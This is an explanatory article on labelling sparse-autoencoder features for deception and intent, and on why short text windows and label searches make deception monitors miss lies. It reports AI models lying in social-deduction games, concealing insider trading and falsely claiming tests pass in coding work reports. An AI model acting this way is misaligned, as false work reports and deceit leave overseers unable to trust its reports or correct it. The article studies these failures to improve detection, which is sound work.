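# Explaining deception and intent features from short text windows

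## Features, automatic labels and why a lie may not show in a short passage

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal components of another respond to. Researchers have extracted tens of millions of such components from a single model, far more than people could inspect by hand. The usual method is to collect short passages in which one component is active and ask a second model what they have in common. This works well when the answer is in the passages. If they all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the description is easy to write and check. Components that respond to lying or to a hidden aim are harder to describe, because it is rarely possible to tell from a sentence alone that it is a lie. That usually depends on something written much earlier or on information that isn't in the text at all.

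### Tokens, activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a stack of layers, each of which computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at every token position. Layers also contain attention, an operation that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. The activation at token 6,000 can therefore reflect a word at token 12, but not one at token 6,001.

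The numbers in an activation are hard to read one at a time, since each tends to take part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million units, and on average fewer than 300 were active at any one token. Leaving out some scaling, their SAEs approximate an activation x as a sum:

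x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each unit i is a feature. Its direction dᵢ is a fixed vector in activation space, its strength fᵢ(x) is a number that varies from token to token, and b is a constant vector. The strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, or zero if the result is negative. Training rewards rebuilding x accurately and penalises total strength, so only a few features are active at once.

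A feature's strength depends only on x, so the SAE does not use neighbouring tokens directly. If the strength reflects distant text, the studied model's attention must already have carried that information into x.

A new feature has an index number but no name. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that labels features in bulk. They run the studied model over a large sample of text and record where each feature is active. They then give a set of these passages, with the active tokens highlighted, to another language model, the explainer, which writes a short description to serve as the feature's label. A scorer, also a language model, uses the label to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the label scores higher when the predictions are accurate. Their passages are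 32 tokens long, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses about the same length.

### What reaches the activation and what reaches the explainer

The strength of a feature at token t comes from an activation that the model computed from tokens 1 to t. The explainer gets perhaps 32 of those tokens. When the cause of the feature's activity lies further back, the explainer's input includes the activity but not the text that caused it.

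For the Golden Gate Bridge this isn't a problem, because the name appears where the feature is active. But labels can hide a feature's dependence on context, even when that context is nearby. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) compared features' activity on words with and without the surrounding text. One feature was active on the word "Africa" in connection with coffee but not in connection with zebras, while other features depended little or not at all on context. The labels didn't show which features depended on context.

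Attention makes it possible for a feature to depend on distant text, but many features don't. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary SAEs often recover token-specific, local patterns because their training treats each token as independent of its neighbours. A feature with a dramatic label may therefore respond to a turn of phrase. Whether a particular feature depends on distant text has to be measured and can't be inferred from its label.

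### Four things a "deception" feature might track

Suppose an explainer has labelled a feature "deception". At least four quite different features could have earned that label.

| What the feature tracks | Where it would be active | Can about 30 tokens show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words about deception | "Fraud", "lied" or "con artist", in a novel, a court report or a dictionary | Yes |
| A scene in which someone deceives | A smuggler tells the guard that the cart holds only hay | Usually, if the passage includes both the act and the truth |
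| The model's own false statement | An assistant asserts something that earlier text or its own belief contradicts | Only if the contradicted fact is in the passage or is common knowledge |
| A lasting aim to mislead | Any text the model writes while it has the aim, including true and helpful text | Hardly ever |

Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking, but they warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. One of their features, labelled "biding time / hiding strength", is active on what look like film subtitles in which characters wait years for revenge. A reader can recognise that theme from a single line, but the feature's activity there is not evidence that the model itself was biding its time.

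The four can also overlap in one feature. When the same researchers forced a feature for secrecy to five times its normal maximum, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user. A feature that responds to scenes of secrecy in other people's writing can thus also push the model's own behavior toward secrecy. The experiment is evidence of what the feature does at an artificially high strength, but it doesn't show whether the feature is active when the model lies unprompted.

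Nobody knows what an aim to mislead would look like in a language model's activations. Bhalla and colleagues model a speaker as choosing each token based on the text so far, some local variables such as grammatical gender, and some high-level variables, including intent, that stay roughly constant over a passage. If a language model represents an aim in that way, the matching feature would stay active for long stretches, on commas and import statements as much as on the misleading sentence. An explainer would then receive many unremarkable fragments and have to guess what they have in common.

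In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The representations they found track the emotion relevant at the current token, and don't by themselves keep a lasting record of any character's feelings. The model can still recover a character's state by attending back to earlier positions. Aims may work the same way, although the study did not test this. If they do, there may be no feature that stays active for as long as the aim lasts, only short bursts of activity where the aim affects the next words. Such bursts are easier to find than constant activity, but the text around them could still look innocent.

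### Lie, falsehood and intent

In everyday use, a lie is a false statement made by a speaker who knows it is false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* and observe that it is easy to check whether the statement is false, but not whether the speaker knows it is. Labels for features need a more exact definition, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give in *Telling FIBS*.

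They define a knowing falsehood for a transcript whose last message is a response r from a model M. Let C be everything before r, including any reasoning the model wrote out for itself. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for M if r asserts at least one statement s that M believes, given C, to be false. A model with mistaken beliefs can therefore utter a knowing falsehood that happens to be true. This differs from the everyday definition, but it is more useful for labelling because a feature can only reflect what the model has represented, not how the world is.

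Everything now hangs on "believes". Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if any one of three tests comes out positive:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
2. The context contains some pressure to deny the statement, and the model affirms it with high probability once a minimal edit removes the pressure.
3. The model does well on a training corpus on which it could not do well without having absorbed the statement.

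A knowing falsehood is contextual if the first test establishes what the model believes. The transcript alone is then enough to identify the falsehood, as long as the model is competent. Every other knowing falsehood is introspective, and identifying it also requires knowing something about the model. An in-between category, called pseudo-contextual, covers falsehoods about well-known facts that any model will have learned in training. For example, if an assistant gives the wrong capital of France, a 30-token passage is enough to catch it.

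Their clearest introspective case uses two model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known trait. Both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it, so only that model is lying. A reader who didn't know which model had written the transcript couldn't tell whether the denial was a lie, even with more of the transcript.

The first test infers belief from the presence of evidence, but a model can overlook evidence, particularly in a long transcript. Suppose an agent reads a test result, does an hour of other work and then misreports the result because it is no longer taking it into account. The definition counts this as a knowing falsehood, though most people would call it a mistake. A feature that responds to conflict between what the model has represented and what it is writing would correctly stay at zero here, but a researcher who had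 labelled the transcript a lie would count that as a miss.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". By this definition, an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience, while a salesman who misleads a customer on purpose can be deceptive even if everything he says is true. The paper also describes a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. This behaviour is deceptive in a sense, but it is more likely a conditioned response than an attempt to make Alice believe anything in particular. Telling the two apart would require varying the situation, for instance by changing what the model takes the listener to know, and seeing whether its behaviour changed too. A single passage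 of any length is not enough for this, because it shows the model's behaviour in only one situation.

This is why Hollinsworth and colleagues set deceptive intent aside and target only falsehoods told knowingly. The Alignment Forum post *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* describes the gap more generally. SAE features are part of a description of the network's algorithm, while strategic deception is described in terms of beliefs and goals, so a detector needs a way to connect the two descriptions. Labeling a feature "intent to deceive" assumes that this connection has already been established.

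### A matched pair

The following example is constructed. A coding agent works through a transcript of 6,000 tokens. Near token 1,200 it runs the test suite, and the tool reports three failed tests. From then on the agent touches only documentation, so the three failures still stand at the end. The transcript closes with a passage of 32 tokens, something like this:

I have updated the README, fixed two typos in the changelog and added a usage example. The branch is ready for review. All tests pass.

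In a twin of this transcript, the tool reports no failures, but the closing passage is the same, word for word. "All tests pass" is true in the twin and a contextual falsehood in the original. Two transcripts form a matched pair when they have the same final passage and the earlier text makes it true in one and false in the other.

Real agents do produce reports like the false one. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. "Unfaithful" is broader than "contextual falsehood" because it includes claims that go beyond what the records establish, some of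 which may be true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs were misleading, either because the agent claimed a full review that its own context contradicted or because it did not disclose the unread files.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It gave agents small repositories in which a shortcut would look like finished work. Most of the fourteen configurations had no run, out of 12, in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Part of the difference may be that short tasks with a one-line instruction probably give agents fewer opportunities to do this than long sessions do. Such rates also do not show whether the agent had noticed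 the contradiction, so they better support the example as text an agent might produce than as a case of knowing deceit.

The model that wrote the pair might have two features, a completion feature that is active whenever an agent announces that its work is finished, and a lie-tracking feature that is active only when such an announcement contradicts the record. Passages for the completion feature come from both kinds of transcript, while passages for the lie-tracking feature come only from transcripts with failed tests. All of the passages end in "All tests pass" or similar words, and the tool output is thousands of tokens outside the window. The two sets of passages therefore look alike, and the explainer would probably label both features "claims that a task is complete". An explainer more inclined to infer deception might label both "false claims of success", which would be correct for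 the lie-tracking feature, but only by luck.

An explainer has a somewhat better chance with natural text, because an agent that misreports its results may also phrase things differently, and the explainer could pick up on the phrasing. The matched pair deliberately removes that clue. The transcripts differ only in the earlier text, so any difference in a feature's strength at the word "pass" must come from there. The lie-tracking feature should differ in strength between the two transcripts, while the completion feature should be about equally strong in both. But even a clear difference wouldn't prove that a feature tracks lying. A feature that only carries forward the fact that some tests failed would behave the same way on this pair, and it would also be active if the agent had honestly reported the three failures.

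## What the explainer is shown

In the matched pair, the explainer reads only the last 32 tokens of each transcript. That limit is a design choice, as are the amount of text the studied model reads while the pipeline records its features and the selection of active passages the explainer sees. In open-source work, these choices often go back to Paulo and colleagues, whose software library, Delphi, is the current standard for labelling SAE features, according to Parkhamchuk and Payne.

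### From ten million tokens to one line

The pipeline starts by running the studied model over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public corpus similar to the pretraining data of the first Llama model. The model processes this text in batches of 256 tokens, each starting with a special beginning-of-text token. No context carries over between batches, so the corpus is split into about 39,000 separate short texts, and the first word of each has no earlier context, even if it comes from the middle of a long article.

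For each feature, the pipeline then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens. The active token can be anywhere in the passage, so it may have anywhere from 0 to 31 tokens of text before it. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after the passage gives their strengths. One worked example in the prompt marks the phrase "over the moon" and lists strengths of 5, 6 and 9 for its three words.

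The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Its instructions are to describe briefly what the examples have in common, without listing several possible interpretations. It doesn't have to mention uninformative examples. The last line of its answer becomes the label, for instance "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence".

These instructions suit a feature whose cause is in the passage. If the cause is elsewhere, the most accurate answer might be that the passages share a topic but the topic doesn't seem to account for the activity, and the prompt leaves little room for that. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) does include an instruction to admit when a pattern is unclear. But only an unusually cautious explainer would do so for passages that all end in "All tests pass", because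 the pattern looks clear.

Paulo and colleagues tried several changes to this step. Their detection score is the scorer's accuracy at identifying passages where the feature is active, and a random label gets about 0.51. The median score was 0.74 with the standard prompt, 0.73 without the strengths and 0.73 when the explainer reasoned step by step. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75, and labels written by a human scored 0.74. So a better explainer barely raised the score when given the same 40 passages. The passages may be limiting the score, but the researchers hadn't tuned the prompt for Claude, and the measure may be too coarse to detect a better label.

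### The case for 32 tokens

Paulo and colleagues state that 32 tokens are enough to explain most features well. They expect their pipeline to do poorly on "long-range" features, which are active over longer contexts, and leave these for future work. They argue that using longer passages would mean either showing fewer of them or paying for a much more powerful explainer, whereas the existing setup labels a million features for about $200. They add that scoring is now cheap enough for users to filter out bad labels easily.

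There is good evidence that many features depend very little on context. The research group EleutherAI described an early version of its pipeline in July 2024, including a test for features that don't depend on the surrounding tokens. The test took features that respond to 20 or fewer distinct tokens, put each of those tokens into a string of 19 random ones, and checked whether the feature was still active. In a sample of 1,000 features from GPT-2, a substantial portion of those in the early layers passed. Even a 32-token window gives the explainer more context than it needs for such a feature.

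Paulo and colleagues also varied the length of the passages directly and found no significant change in scores. Two things weaken this evidence. Every feature in the comparison had to be active somewhere in a 256-token batch, which excluded any feature that needs more preceding text than that. The result is also a median over several hundred features, so it would hardly change if a dozen of them got much better labels. The result supports using 32 tokens for a typical feature, but a deception feature may not be typical.

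Longer passages leave room for fewer of them, but the loss from having fewer is small at first. With 10 passages instead of 40, the median detection score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Ten passages of 128 tokens contain the same 1,280 tokens as forty passages of 32, so an explainer could read four times as far back with a small loss in score. That is still far too short for the matched pair, where the test results are about 4,800 tokens before the false claim. A single passage of that length would be almost four times the whole budget.

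A more serious problem with the argument about filtering is that a label can miss the distant cause and still score well. Suppose the lie-tracking feature gets the label "claims that a task is complete". The label fits every active passage. The scorer has to distinguish these from randomly drawn inactive passages, hardly any of which will contain such a claim, so the wrong label would score well and pass the filter. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that random inactive passages can't show whether a feature responds to a token in a specific context or to that token in general.

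### Collection context, display window and scoring window

Showing the explainer longer passages would not be enough to fix this, because three separate lengths are involved. The collection context is the text the studied model reads when the pipeline records its features. The display window is the part of that text the explainer sees, and the scoring window is the part the scorer sees. In the standard pipeline, the collection context is 256 tokens and the display window is 32. The scoring window also appears to be about 32 tokens, since one scoring method needs 4,000 input tokens for 100 passages.

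With a collection context of 256 tokens, the studied model processes "All tests pass" in the matched pair without the test results in its context. It cannot represent the contradiction, so the lie-tracking feature should stay at zero in both transcripts. Extending the display window to 2,000 tokens would not help, because the feature would still have no active passages to display. It could even mislead the explainer if the pipeline fetched the extra text from the original document, because the explainer might attribute a feature's activity to words that were not in the studied model's context.

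If the collection context is 8,000 tokens and the explainer and scorer windows stay at 32, the lie-tracking feature activates where it should, but the explainer isn't shown the evidence that explains why. Even if a researcher supplied the correct label, such as "claims that contradict an earlier tool result", it would score poorly, because the scorer couldn't distinguish a false "All tests pass" from a true one. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring label would then discard the correct one and keep "claims that a task is complete". Finding, explaining and confirming such a feature requires all three windows to be long enough to include the evidence.

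A typical token also has less history than the batch length suggests. The fiftieth token has only 49 tokens before it, however long the batch is. If a feature depends on something exactly 200 tokens back, only about 22% of the positions in a 256-token batch have enough history for it to be active. In a 1,024-token batch, about 80% do. If the feature depends on something 2,000 tokens back, no position in either batch has enough history.

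This skews the examples as well as reducing their number. A feature that tracks contradictions at any distance would activate in a 256-token batch only when the two statements are close together. Its passages might come mostly from arguments, corrections and badly edited web pages, so the explainer could reasonably label it "disagreement" or "inconsistent wording". That label would fit the collected passages but would not indicate what the feature does in a long agent transcript.

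Paulo and colleagues measured how many features the collection step misses. They used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 features and trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens. With 256-token batches of RedPajama-v2, an average of 30% of the features in a layer were active at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, only 5% were never active. So about a tenth of the features appeared only when the model read more text at a time.

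Changing the corpus made an even bigger difference. The researchers repeated the count on the Pile, a public collection closer to the SAEs' training data. Even with 256-token batches, only 1% of the features were never active, and the share with fewer than 200 activations fell to 15%. The right kind of short text was therefore enough to activate most of the features that had been inactive on RedPajama-v2.

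That is reassuring for features in general, but less so for deception. One percent of 131,000 is about 1,300 features in each layer. The other 99% were active at least once within 256 tokens, but not necessarily for their usual reason. And a corpus of mostly web pages, books and code probably contains very few passages in which an assistant contradicts its own tool results, however long the batches are. The researchers found that in smaller SAEs, with 16,000 features, only around 10% of features had fewer than 200 activations on RedPajama-v2, and they suggest that larger SAEs learn more features specific to particular data. A feature for false work reports would probably be one of these. Someone looking for it should collect activations on full-length agent transcripts.

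### Choosing the passages

A common feature may be active in thousands of passages, and the explainer gets 40 at most. The simplest choice is to take the passages where the feature is strongest. Another is to draw at random from all active passages. A third, stratified sampling, divides the passages into bands by activation strength and takes the same number from each. Paulo and colleagues sample across the range of strengths by default, following earlier work at Anthropic. According to EleutherAI, that work used 49 examples from different quantiles.

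The choice of examples matters little on average. Median detection was 0.74 for random and stratified sampling and 0.72 for the strongest passages. But the choice can matter a great deal for individual features, in either direction. One feature got a label about buffers that separate or protect things when the explainer saw only the strongest passages. Examples from the whole range showed that it was also active on "buff", "buffs" and the name Buffy, and the broader label raised detection from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages worked better. They were clearly about food, often leftovers, and gave a label that scored 0.89. The random sample led the explainer to a vague description of prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

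The strongest passages thus tend to show only part of what a feature responds to, while a wide sample can obscure its main theme with noise. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who examined labels from the standard pipeline by hand, found that the strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which made up more than 98% of the total, often look much noisier. Of the first 50 features they checked in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 19 had unsatisfactory labels. Seven of these labels covered the feature's activity poorly, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next words, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. None of these categories is for features activated by something outside the passage. Such features may be rare in a small model, or just hard to notice by hand.

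A deception feature could easily have either problem. Suppose it activates most strongly on words such as "fraud" and "con artist", and more weakly when an assistant makes a false claim about its own work. A sample of the strongest passages would yield a label about the vocabulary of fraud. A broader sample would include some of the false claims, but at 32 tokens these would look like ordinary status updates. The explainer would have good reason to treat them as uninformative, and under the standard prompt, it needn't mention uninformative examples. The label would then omit the passages most relevant to the model's own honesty.

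Getting a similar label from a new draw of passages is poor evidence that the label is reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues compared labels from five separate draws of ten passages, each taken from a feature's 100 strongest. The wording of the labels stayed similar across draws, but the scores did not. On three of their four measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. For a long-range feature, similar wording is even weaker evidence, because every draw cuts off the same distant text and the explainer can make the same mistake each time.

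### Window lengths in other pipelines

The practice of showing an explainer short passages predates SAE features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write labels for individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in the much smaller GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw the five 64-token excerpts in which the neuron was most active, as a list of tokens with a number beside each showing the neuron's activity. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, which by GPT-4's estimate means that the label accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active.

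Later pipelines explained SAE features instead of neurons and changed the number and choice of passages, but didn't consistently make the passages longer. The table gives passage lengths in tokens.

| Pipeline | Collection context | Display window | Scoring window | Passages per label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 neurons (2023) | 64 | 64 | 64 | 5 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 256 | 32 | About 32 | 40 |
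| van der Ben and colleagues | 32 | 32 | 32 | Up to 10 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 128 | Up to 33 | Up to 33 | Up to 30 |

None of these collection contexts would let the studied model connect the false claim in the matched pair with the failed tests. The display windows are similar, but they differ in which text the explainer can see around the active token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, each passage consists of the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. In the standard pipeline, the active token can be anywhere in the passage, so much of the text may come after it. Later text can't have caused the activity, although it may show what the feature leads up to. Passages that end at the active token are therefore more useful to an explainer looking for a cause.

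Van der Ben and colleagues cut all their text to 32 tokens, citing the findings of Paulo and colleagues. But Paulo and colleagues shortened only the passages they displayed, after their model had read up to 256 tokens. In the newer setup, the studied model apparently never reads more than 32 tokens, so a feature that depends on the previous paragraph cannot activate. This does little harm to the newer paper's purpose, which is to test whether scores are stable across pipelines, but it would be a poor setting to copy for labelling deception features.

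The corpus in that study was also small, at 10,000 sequences, or 320,000 tokens. Of 300 features sampled from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, 258 were active at least once on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia. Only 143 had at least ten active passages on the Pile. Some labels therefore rest on fewer than ten passages of 32 tokens, and a reader can't tell which ones from the label alone.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight evaluations for comparing SAEs, adopts the labelling and scoring method of Paulo and colleagues. Its test passages cover a range of activation strengths, with random passages as controls. A high interpretability score in the benchmark therefore means that labels predict activity within passages of whatever length the evaluation uses, but it is not evidence that the labels capture long-range causes. The same limitation applies to many labels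 on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Paulo and colleagues worked with the site to release their labels for several Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B SAEs, so a "deception" label from that release is based on 32-token passages.

It is therefore worth looking up all three lengths in the paper or code that produced a label before relying on it. Little prompts authors to report them. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist of what papers should disclose about automatic labelling: the corpus, the number of passages and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. The checklist omits window lengths, so two papers could give identical answers to every item even if the model studied in one had read 32 tokens at a time and the model studied in the other had read 8,000.

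## Testing deception labels on transcripts with known lies

A feature's label is in effect a prediction about where the feature will be active, so an obvious way to check a "deception" label is to see whether the feature is active when a model lies. The scoring step of a standard pipeline hardly ever does this, because it draws its passages from web text, where lies told by models are scarce. Checking the label requires a separate test on transcripts where the researcher already knows which statements are lies.

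### The procedure

1. Search the labels for words such as "deception", "lying" and "concealment", and fix the list of candidate features before looking at any results.
2. Collect transcripts in which the model tells a known lie, and mark the tokens that state it.
3. Give each transcript an honest twin, ideally the other half of a matched pair.
4. Run the studied model over the whole of every transcript. Record each candidate's strength at the marked tokens, in the rest of the model's reply and in the text before it.
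5. Set a threshold on some of the transcripts and count errors on the others. A miss is a lie during which the feature stays below the threshold. A false alarm is an honest twin in which it rises above it.

Results on lies alone are easy to misread. Suppose a feature is active on 90 of 100 lies, but also on 85 of their 100 honest twins. It misses few lies but barely helps distinguish them from honest statements. The AUROC is a common measure that reflects both missed lies and false alarms. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means the feature is consistently more active on the honest statements.

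Results also depend on which part of the transcript the researcher measures. The LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compared replies in which a deceptive model organism from Anthropic concealed something with replies in which it confessed. After a correction for testing many features at once, 43 features differed between the two. The difference appeared when the features were measured on the assistant's replies alone, but not when they were pooled over the whole conversation.

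A single twin may not be enough, because a feature that only records that the tests failed would also distinguish the matched pair. A third transcript, in which the agent reports the failures honestly, would identify such a feature. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a large set of this kind from Among Us, a game in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew. It contains true and false public statements from both impostors and crewmates, with 1,616 of each of the four kinds. A language model checked each statement twice against what the player knew, and the researchers kept only those that received the same judgment both times. They left out statements that mislead without asserting anything false. A feature for being an impostor should be active on everything impostors say, while a feature for false statements should be active on false statements from both roles.

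### The Secret Agenda game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception labels on lies told in an adapted version of Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret factions. This version has three Liberals, one Fascist and a Fascist Leader, who wins at once if the others elect him president. The studied model receives a prewritten transcript in which it is the Fascist Leader, five rounds have passed and the others are about to vote on it. Two players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the incoming president can pardon any violation. The model then writes its speech, and if it claims to be a Liberal, it has lied.

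The claim "I am a Liberal" is a contextual falsehood, because the transcript includes the model's role. But the role assignment comes more than a thousand words before the speech, so a 32-token window around the claim would not include it. The game therefore resembles the matched pair, with a secret role in place of the failed tests.

All 38 models, including ones from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, lied at least once. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. Changing the theme made little difference, since all six models that played a version with Snails and Slugs also lied. Some of the lies were clearly deliberate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reasoned before its speech that nobody could verify its role and that claiming to be a Liberal was the most effective strategy.

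The researchers then looked at features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They searched the labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching features were active in transcripts of the game. They also used a few examples from an earlier experiment, in which a model acting as a stock trader hid its use of insider information from its managers.

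| Gemma Scope feature | Label | Activity during the lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Dormant in most examples |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Dormant in most examples |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Dormant in most examples |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Dormant in most examples |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

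An appendix makes this result slightly less clear by describing features 14971 and 1741, along with 5665, as "consistently flagged". This description fits the main text if it refers to the keyword search, but contradicts the main text if it refers to activity during the lies.

The one active feature is hard to interpret without a matching honest transcript. Every player in the game has a secret role, so a feature for secrecy might be just as active when a real Liberal truthfully claims to be one. A matching transcript would be easy to make by changing the assigned role from Fascist Leader to Liberal and keeping the speech the same. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no such comparison and list additional control conditions as future work.

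### Steering more than 100 features

A feature could be dormant in one model and still matter in another, so the researchers also tried to change the lying directly by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's strength while the model writes. They steered Llama 3.3 70B in the Snails against Slugs game, using an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. They picked more than 100 features by hand, covering deception, dishonesty, scheming, concealment and identity, and set their strengths between −1 (complete suppression) and +1 (maximum).

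Setting the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" feature to −1 or +1 did not stop the model from falsely claiming to be a Snail. As a check on the method, the researchers suppressed a feature for bananas, which did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Raising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to its maximum produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced honest answers. So the feature that most reliably produced confessions had a label about grammar. This is some evidence that searching labels for "deception" misses relevant features.

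But failed steering is weak evidence about whether a label is right. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes how well a feature matches the text it responds to from how strongly it affects what the model writes next. In Gemma 2 models, features that scored well on the first measure were relatively poor for steering, even when they looked relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that picking the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. So a feature could be active on every lie without influencing whether the model lies.

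Other experiments on the same model suggest that its deception features affect its behaviour. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered six Goodfire features related to deception and roleplay, including one with the same "tactical deception" label. They prompted the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. It said yes nearly every time when the features were suppressed, and much less often when they were amplified. Steering clearly changed the model's answers, but this doesn't show that the features control honesty, because nobody knows the true answer.

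Steering may also reduce lying in games. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a direction for honesty in the model's full activations instead of an SAE feature. Steering only the two impostors in Among Us along this direction cut their win rate from 51% to 5% or 20%, depending on the method. The drop doesn't prove that they lied less, although the methods caused no measurable loss of ability. The failure in Secret Agenda may therefore be due more to steering one labelled feature at a time than to Llama 3.3 70B lacking an internal representation of honesty.

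### The insider-trading comparison

DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast these failures with a second analysis that did not select features by label. They wrote 149 prompts in which a model acting as a stock trader could use insider information, and ran them on a compressed version of the 70B Llama model. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found the trade without making it, or did anything else, which they counted as refusal. Most responses fell into this last group.

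They then averaged each feature's activity over the trading responses and over the refusals, and ranked the features by the difference. They used two SAEs, one for an 8B Llama model and one for the 70B model, each with about 65,000 features. They also plotted the responses with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto two dimensions so that similar items lie close together. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters for both SAEs.

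The researchers conclude that SAE activity as a whole carries a signal that is not captured by the labels. But they compared trading with refusing rather than lying with telling the truth, so a model that made an illegal trade and openly admitted it would count as having traded. The features that best separated the groups in the 8B model had labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, which is about what one would expect for text that places an order. With 65,000 features and only 149 responses, some large differences will also arise by chance. This analysis therefore provides little evidence that unlabelled features detect deception where labelled ones fail.

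### How much the Secret Agenda results can support

The evidence that models will lie in this game is fairly strong, although the samples are small and uneven. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers lost some records when a hosting service closed. They had no computing budget and used free or personal accounts. The prompt also contains an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies aren't spontaneous.

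The evidence about labels is weaker. It covers a handful of Gemma Scope features and includes no matched honest transcripts. The researchers found that existing labels did not predict feature activity during lies, which is a useful warning to anyone who wants to monitor a model by searching its feature labels for the word "deception". But they did not vary the length of the collection context, the display window or the scoring window, so the result gives no reason to blame short passages in particular.

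In one variant, the teams are called Truthers and Liars. The paper labels "I am a Liar" a lie when Qwen2.5-72B writes it, and "I am aligned with the Liars" an honest admission when Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes it. Both labels can be correct only if the two models were on different teams, which a reader can't tell from the sentences alone.

### Labels that did better, and false alarms

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) got more encouraging results from Goodfire features. They selected the features that differed most between answers written under instructions to be honest and under instructions to be dishonest, rather than starting from labels. They then tested these features on their game, which has five crewmates and two impostors. In this test, AUROC measures how well a feature separates impostors from crewmates.

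| Label | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Five more features scored between 0.500 and 0.526, no better than guessing. The labels were a poor guide to which features would work. "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" seem equally promising as labels, but the first feature was more active for impostors and the second for crewmates. The researchers suggest that the second may respond to people analysing deception instead of practising it. This would make sense in a game where the crew spends its meetings arguing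 about who is lying.

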